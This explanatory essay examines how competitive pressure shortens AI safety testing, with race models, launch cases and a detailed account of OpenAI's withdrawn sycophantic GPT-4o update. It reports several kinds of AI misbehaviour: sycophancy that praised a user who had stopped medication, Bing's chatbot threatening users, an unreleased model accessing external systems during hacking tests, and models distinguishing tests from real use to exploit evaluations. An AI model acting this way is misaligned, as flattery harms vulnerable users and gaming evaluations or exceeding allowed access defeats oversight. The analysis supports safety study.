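# Release pressure in AI product launches: how small safety gaps become large incidents, and the checks proposed to stop them

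## How an AI product reaches the public

Release pressure means the commercial or competitive reasons a company has to launch an AI product sooner than its safety work would justify. The products are mostly general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, which can do many kinds of tasks. A few companies build the leading ones, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic and Meta. They compete for the same customers, so a launch by one gives the others a reason to hurry. The largest of these products have hundreds of millions of users, and a company can replace the model behind such a product for all of them in a day or two, along with any faults its testers missed.

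Whether haste causes harm is a difficult factual question. Answering it requires some knowledge of the usual steps between training a model and launching it, because a company in a hurry might cut them.

### From training to launch

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape, divides the process into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model, post-train it, combine it with other software, deploy it, and then monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap, and different firms sometimes handle different stages.

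Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, which gradually learns their patterns. This produces a base model, which contains a wide range of information but has had little training in how to answer a person.

Post-training shapes how a model behaves. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's method, and was written after the company had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness,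 safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The researchers who set up the training choose how much each signal counts, which affects how the model behaves. They are therefore the first people who can create or prevent a harmful behaviour, before any launch review begins.

A company can stop at this stage, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. Companies also use models in-house before a public release, or without one. A check just before launch comes too late to catch problems during this internal deployment.

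The next step is to turn a model, such as GPT-5, into a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers can also add filters that block harmful requests or answers. A safety gap is a harmful behaviour or missing safeguard that is still present when a product launches. It can be in the model, which may have learned a harmful behaviour in training, or in the software around it, where a necessary filter may have been left out.

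Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. Developers tend to alternate between post-training and testing until the results look right, so testing has no natural end and somebody has to decide when it is over.

As of May 2025, OpenAI tested its candidate models in several ways. Standard question sets measured skill in mathematics, coding and conversation, along with personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked with each model, which they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers on subjects like suicide and health. If a model might be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable anywhere, staff checked whether its release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These models, and models that opened up a risky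 new kind of use, also went through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Both employees and outsiders took part.

Only some of these tests could stop a launch. OpenAI described its safety evaluations as "blocking", while its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) served more to track progress. A blocking test acts as a release gate, a point in development that a model or feature may pass only if it meets stated conditions. A company can run many tests and still have no gate if it has not decided beforehand which results would stop a launch. OpenAI said in the same post that it would start to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

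A candidate that got this far went into an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others get the old one, and the company compares their reactions. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These mainly measure what people like, so a harm that users enjoy or do not notice can go undetected.

The company then decides whether to launch. OpenAI's account of this step refers only to "we" and names no office or committee. Outsiders take part as red teamers and as users in the A/B test, but they have no vote in either role. A company may put its reasons in writing as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the firm that stands to profit from the launch usually also judges whether the evidence is good enough.

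After launch, staff monitor feedback and usage. If something is wrong, they can quickly change the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, or they can carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one. A rollback is slower. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for the one in April 2025, after two days of monitoring the update in use.

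A company could miss a dangerous ability even if it took as long as it wanted to test a model. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### New models, updates, features and open weights

How much of this routine a product goes through depends on the kind of launch, and a new flagship model goes through the most. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a system card, a long public document on the model's testing and risks. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red teamers, and found the new model safer. OpenAI had also slowed the release to add safety tests after judging that the model's hacking ability could reach the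 "critical" level, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Those rules form the company's safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added a second document to show how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

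Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. In a staged release like this, a company gives a product to a small or selected group, then widens access step by step. OpenAI held back the riskiest part, advanced cybersecurity work, for longer. In *Path to Astra*, a post from before the launch, it reserved that work for a group of testers at first.

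An update to an existing model typically gets less review than a new model, though it reaches the same audience. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the year after its launch in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them, and evaluated the combination. But the company described its safety tests in public system cards only for "big new launches", and it reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new uses. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is surely right when a small update reaches as many people as a large one.

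A new feature can change what people can do with a model without changing the model itself. OpenAI built dots, a set of always-on agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), on top of Astra. The company covered them in an appendix to the existing Astra system card on 29 September 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and on 2 December it began to extend dots to paying users worldwide. An appendix may be adequate, but a developer adding a feature risks relying on model tests that weren't designed for the new use, or adding a tool and forgetting the filter for it. Image editing in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, launched without adequate safeguards.

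A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves. Users of a closed-weight model send requests to the company's computers, and the weights stay there. The company publishes the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, listed a new open-weight model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to add filters. Monitoring and rollback, the last two steps of the ordinary path, are mostly impossible, so any safety gap in the published weights is permanent.

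### Pace and reach

AI product launches now follow each other quickly. Google released four models in its cheaper, faster Flash line within 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The same summer, its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed the June date that chief executive Sundar Pichai had given and was still in testing in early September. When Meta released its own new model that week, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" on X. Google later released Gemini 4 Neon, and Artificial Analysis wrote that the company "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

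ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to an OpenAI briefing reported in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI acknowledges that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that Google's Gemini had 950 million users in July, but that figure is monthly and not directly comparable. The same article reports that ChatGPT was reaching its first billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after a user backlash and stronger competition. Missing a growth target gives a company a reason to want its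 next launch out soon.

When one system serves this many people at once, a rare or small failure can turn into many cases, an effect called scale amplification. If the 1.2 billion figure is accurate, a harmful behaviour that affects one user in 100,000 each week would affect 12,000 people a week.

### The chain from haste to harm

The worry about release pressure is at bottom a causal claim, and it has four links:

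1. Under release pressure, a company shortens its checks, skips some of them or overrides their results.

2. A safety gap that fuller checks would have caught is still there at launch.

3. Scale amplification turns the gap into many cases.

4. Regulatory lag, the time between a harm appearing and a rule or enforcement decision that addresses it, allows the harm to go on.

Each link can fail separately, and a real incident need not involve all four.

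OpenAI was under clear competitive pressure in the summer of 2026 but still slowed Astra down. Google kept its flagship in testing past the promised month despite mockery from a rival, though perhaps for reasons of quality rather than safety. Neither delay proves that the testing was sufficient, but both companies extended their schedules.

The second link is hard to establish. Cutting a check does no damage if there was nothing to find. Even without haste, a gap can get through because nobody thought to test for it or because the model behaved differently under test. A harmful launch is therefore not enough to show that more time would have closed the gap. That requires further evidence, such as a test the company dropped or a warning it set aside to meet a release date.

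If a company releases a product to a small group first and finds a fault there, the fault doesn't reach large numbers of people. But some misuse is grave enough to do serious harm without many users, such as when one attacker has a model that can break into well-protected systems.

Companies sometimes act before regulators do. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, long before any new rule could have made a difference. When rules do come late, the reason can be something other than negligence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

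## Why competition shortens safety testing, and how much it has

A company deciding whether to test a model for another month has to weigh the profit from launching now against what it expects to pay for problems the extra month would have caught. Competition raises the profit from launching now. The company can expect to pay little even when the expected harm is large, because much of the harm from a bad launch may fall on people outside the company.

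### When cutting a test pays

Suppose that a company can launch a few weeks earlier by dropping some tests. Let G be the extra profit, Δp the increase in the chance of a serious incident, and L the total loss from such an incident, counting everyone it hurts. The company itself bears only a share of that loss, λ, through lawsuits, fines and customers who leave. If it cares only about profit, it drops the tests when

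G > Δp × λ × L

The rest of the loss, (1 − λ) × L, falls on other people and does not affect the company's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is $20 million, Δp is 2 percentage points and L is $5 billion. Dropping the tests then adds $100 million of expected harm, five times the profit. But a company that bears a tenth of the loss expects to pay only $10 million, so it drops them. It would keep the tests if it bore more than a fifth of the loss.

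Competition increases what a company gains by releasing a product sooner. A company with no rivals loses a few weeks of sales by waiting, but one whose competitor is about to launch may also lose customers permanently. Much of the gain from hurrying is business taken from the competitor, which is of little benefit to anyone else.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect a low λ in AI, though it does not use the symbol. All three authors were then at OpenAI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so they cannot reliably refuse to pay for an unsafe one. Many of the people an AI system can hurt are not customers. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so λ shrinks as the disaster gets bigger. The company may also misjudge Δp, since neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are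 hard to predict.

Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The researchers assume that AI companies care only about profit so that they can analyse a worst case. In practice, staff and investors often care about the effects of a company's products, which makes cutting tests less attractive than the inequality suggests.

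### A race between two companies

Two companies can end up cutting tests even when both would prefer not to, as a simple game with invented payoffs shows. Companies A and B are about to launch similar products in a market worth $100 million. All figures below are in millions of dollars. If they launch together, they get 50 each. If one launches first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, but the only way to launch first is to cut testing. Cutting testing also adds a 10% chance of an incident that would cost 400 in total, for an expected cost of 40. The company responsible pays a quarter of the cost of any incident, so its own expected cost is 10. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

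| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A cuts testing | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by cutting testing. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B tests fully, and 40 instead of 20 if B cuts too. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut, launch at the same time anyway, and get 40 each when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders bear another 60 of expected harm, which does not appear in the table.

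Cutting safety testing is worth 30 to each company before costs, either as a lead gained or as a lead denied to the other. The race ends when cutting costs a company more than that. If courts made each company pay for all the harm it caused, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 40, and both companies would test fully. If each paid for only half the harm, cutting would cost it 20, so both would still cut and each would end up with 30. Victims would get more compensation but be no safer. In this example, liability changes the companies' behaviour only if λ, the share of the harm they pay for, exceeds three quarters.

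To deter violations, a shared rule requiring full testing would need an expected penalty above 20, on top of the 10 a company already expects to pay. A fine of 50 is enough if regulators catch half of the violations, but not if they catch a third. A promise between A and B with no penalty doesn't change the payoffs, so each could still earn 20 more by breaking it.

Customers can also end the race by making an early launch less valuable. If enough of them wait for the tested product, the first company gets 55 instead of 80. It then gains 5 by launching early but loses 10. This works only if customers know which product was tested more fully, and usually only the company knows that.

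### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, which only one team can win, but they note that it also fits other technology races with a large prize for coming first.

The model has n competing teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

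When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but as μ gets smaller, a team can increasingly make up for a lack of skill by being reckless.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ on average. Lower safety hurts only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

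s = μ / (en)

or full safety if μ is at least en. Extra teams lower s because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
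|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More competitors raise the risk in all three rows, and so does more information. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the second-placed team, so it takes few precautions when that lead is narrow. Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 60% risk to 20%.

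Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than just their own.

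Nobody knows the value of μ or e for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. The result about information is still worrying, because AI companies publish benchmark scores and outside firms rank their models within days, which puts the industry much closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. The model fits product launches less well in assuming one race with one winner, since a chatbot company that comes second this month still earns money and can come first next month.

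### Why companies might cooperate anyway

Askell and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because the race repeats. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and expects the others to do the same. The companies can still compete over everything else.

A company should cooperate, in their analysis, if that has the higher expected payoff given p, the probability that the other company will cooperate too. Five things make this more likely:

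- high trust, meaning a high p
- a large payoff when both cooperate
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that defects alone
- a poor payoff when both defect

In the invented game above, trusting B would not stop A from cutting its tests. If p is the probability that B tests fully, testing fully is worth 20 + 30p to A and cutting is worth 40 + 30p, so A cuts even if it is certain that B will not. Trust can change A's choice only if the payoffs change. Suppose that customers punish a company for being less careful than its rival, so that cutting while B tests fully pays A 45 instead of 70. Cutting is then worth 40 + 5p, and A should test fully if it is more than 80% sure that B will. Companies in that position have good reason to show each other how they are testing.

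Repetition can have a similar effect. If A and B expect many more launches, and each will test fully until the other cheats, a company that cheats gets 70 once and 40 from each later launch, instead of 50 every time. A company gains nothing by cheating as long as it values the next launch at least two thirds as much as the current one. But this only works if each company can see whether the other cheated, and companies rarely publish how long they tested a model or what they left out.

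Askell and colleagues warn that distrust, like trust, can reinforce itself. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Askell and colleagues also compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body with the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The nuclear body has a better reputation, possibly because it has the backing of a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would face the same enforcement problem.

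They also question how much a company gains by releasing first. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the benefit of being first. If so, that benefit (G) is smaller than executives think, and some of the haste is a business error. But executives' belief in the benefit is enough to make companies cut tests, even if the belief is wrong.

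### Launches under pressure, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch that the race was starting that day. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That is hard to accept in full, because a tester can hold a two-hour conversation just as Roose did. Public, first-hand evidence shows the competitive pressure and the chatbot's faults, but it does not show that Microsoft cut a test to meet the launch date.

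There is better evidence on that point for OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024. That July, a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described pressure on the safety team to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to keep the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The tests took a single week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

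OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners, and that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the testing team, also unnamed but speaking for the company, confirmed that the tests were done in a week. He called the timing "squeezed" but considered it long enough to complete them. The team had done dry runs beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

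The fallback was a sensible precaution, because it meant a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between safety and its launch date. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews such results, had limited time to analyse them. This is good evidence that a launch date shortened a safety test, since the company's representative agreed about the test's length and said that the team did not want to repeat it. It is not evidence that the tests missed anything, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

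### Raine v. OpenAI

The same launch is now at issue in court. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco state court that August (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). They allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to the day before Google was due to present a competing Gemini model, which reduced months of planned safety evaluation to seven days (summarised by PPC Land). They argue that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025).

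Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Raine had misused the product.

Other families have sued on similar grounds. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. These suits do not yet add much independent evidence about the testing. The Carrier complaint repeats the launch-party remark from the Post's investigation, and Tech Justice Law Project used the word "squeezed" in a press release about another group of suits. Internal documents or sworn testimony could show much more, including whether anyone warned Altman about the specific harm.

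That question matters because the tests in the Post's account were for catastrophic risks. A second week of checking whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon would probably have revealed nothing about how it responds to a suicidal teenager over several months. To connect the haste to the death, the families need to show that OpenAI also dropped or shortened a test for such behaviour, or ignored a warning. The plaintiffs in the suits covered by the press release do allege internal warnings that the model was manipulative and too eager to please.

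By late 2026 the families' cases had reached a San Francisco courtroom, but it was still unsettled whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The Raine lawsuit's account of a rushed launch is therefore best treated as an allegation, except for the one-week test, which OpenAI's representative confirmed.

Whatever the suits establish about 2024, they may affect later launches by making the company bear more of the loss. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, adding to those from private plaintiffs. Many of the states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

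### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to work on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a more capable model that OpenAI was about to release. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person involved in testing o3, who called the change "a recipe for disaster" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

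Critics also complained about what OpenAI tested. Testers can fine-tune a model, training it further on specialised data such as biology, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. This is expensive and needs outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older and weaker models. Staff also sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that the company changed before launch. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

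OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious than the headline about testing being cut to days, because automation could explain why a test takes less time but not why a company would leave one out. The Decoder pointed out that no binding global rule required those tests, and the two-company game predicts that firms will cut back on safety in that situation.

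Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limits. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already carried out safety tests and red teaming. It published a short card in mid-April, but outside experts complained that it contained little detail. The delay does not prove that Google skipped any tests, but for about three weeks people outside the company could not check. Customers cannot reward a developer for careful testing if they have no way to see it.

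### The pace in 2026

Releases have since become more frequent. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, about 35 days apart on average. At that pace, a model tested for six months, as GPT-4 was, would be about five releases behind when it launched. A company could still test every model for that long by running tests in parallel, but few would want to sell models that far out of date. In September alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published the safety appendix for its dots agents.

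Frequent releases may also mean smaller changes, which need less new testing. Companies also sometimes delay a release despite competition, as OpenAI did with Astra. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that around the time of the August announcement, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and members of Congress demanded answers. The inequality would predict a delay under those conditions, because λ had just risen sharply. A company alarmed by what its model had done would also delay, and outsiders cannot tell which reason counted for more.

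### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

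For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies make cost-effective efforts.

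Under business as usual, competition had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. One expert thought there were very easy ways to reduce the competition and suggested that developers set up a mutual insurance company through which they could police each other. Another compared AI with the car and chemical industries, where, in that expert's view, firms had knowingly sold harmful products.

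The large drop could mean that experts think the race is fairly easy to slow. Saeri and colleagues caution that the drop could also be partly because a higher starting figure has further to fall. They also note that experts may have had different mitigations in mind.

The study is weak evidence that haste causes harm. The definition of competitive dynamics given to the experts already included an increased risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", so the question assumed the link that needs testing. The experts were also reading the same news as everyone else, and one cited Adam Raine's death as a reason for a high rating. Many had volunteered or been recruited through colleagues, and volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They were AI risk specialists with no proven forecasting record, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher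 probabilities than good forecasters do. The study does show that, in late 2025, people who work on these risks considered competition one of the most serious.

### Does a shorter test mean a worse one?

The number of days spent on safety testing is a crude measure of how thorough it was. A company that has automated its tests can run more of them in a week than its staff could once do by hand in a month, and can repeat them on every new version. Much of GPT-4's six months of testing may have gone into working out what to test, and later teams could reuse that work.

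But this works best for dangers that somebody has already thought of. According to Windows Central's account of the Financial Times report, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities two months into their work. Staff can write a quick test for an ability once they know about it, but finding a new one takes people with time to explore, and a few days of testing leaves little time for that. So shorter testing probably reduces the chance of catching unfamiliar problems, even if it catches familiar ones as well as before.

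Most of the reports come from staff who would not give their names. Many AI employees had signed confidentiality agreements, which gave them a reason to stay anonymous, and in June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI staff published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. Still, readers cannot check what an unnamed tester saw, or whether that person knew about tests elsewhere in the company. The reports are most reliable where the company agreed with them, as OpenAI did about the single week of testing for GPT-4o.

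Academic research has not yet filled the gap. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and describes "temporal compression", in which faster development leaves less time for safety checks and turns reviews into a formality. The study relies on company documents, public statements and published reports, and is not designed to establish cause and effect. Frimpong notes that there has been little empirical work on how ethical concerns lose influence inside these companies.

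There also seems to be no public dataset that links the length of testing to later incidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. To test the link, researchers would also need to know how long each company tested each system, what the tests covered and how many people used the product. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies have reason to spend longest testing the models that worry them most. Longer testing might therefore go with more incidents even if every extra week made the product safer. A fairer comparison would use similar models from one company, with launch dates that moved for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's announcement, but only the companies have the records for that.

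## How a ChatGPT update passed its checks and had to be withdrawn

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. On 2 May OpenAI published a detailed account of the launch, including what its tests had shown, which outsiders seldom learn. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

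### Why flattery is a safety matter

Sycophancy in a chatbot means flattering users, or agreeing with them, against their own interest. In one of the sillier April examples, a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an alarming example, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Someone in that state may need a doctor, and praise makes them less likely to look for one.

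OpenAI accepted that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this. Later research suggests that the harm extends to people who are not in crisis. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems advising on personal relationships endorse a user's actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. In a *Science* paper of March 2026, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to act well towards others and makes them more dependent.

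Sycophancy was a known problem before April 2025. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy, but the company's launch checks did not include a test for it.

### Improvements that combined badly

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic when combined with the others.

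One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

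| Weight on main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If three changes each take 10 percentage points off the main signal, the candid answer still scores higher after any one of them, but the flattering answer scores higher after all three. Training then makes flattery more likely. Testing each change alone would not reveal this.

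OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the effects of changing memory or data are not as simple as this. The company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, employees who later examined the failed version reached a similar diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

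The update's aim may have added to the risk. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had adjusted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". An April 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### What the checks measured

Engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The version the company eventually released was called HH internally.

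HH generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are standard question sets, including those about behaviour, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

HH also did well on the safety evaluations. These mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, whereas sycophancy usually harms the user, who may have asked for nothing forbidden. The evaluations did include questions on suicide and health, which are more relevant to sycophancy, but a model can answer a direct question about suicide responsibly and still encourage a delusion that someone describes with pride. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new uses, so this update probably did not get any.

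Users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The test could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. It was an especially poor check on this update because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also among the results OpenAI used to judge it, so any bias in the ratings would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

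Only the expert testers noticed something wrong. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, ran the hands-on "vibe check" and thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

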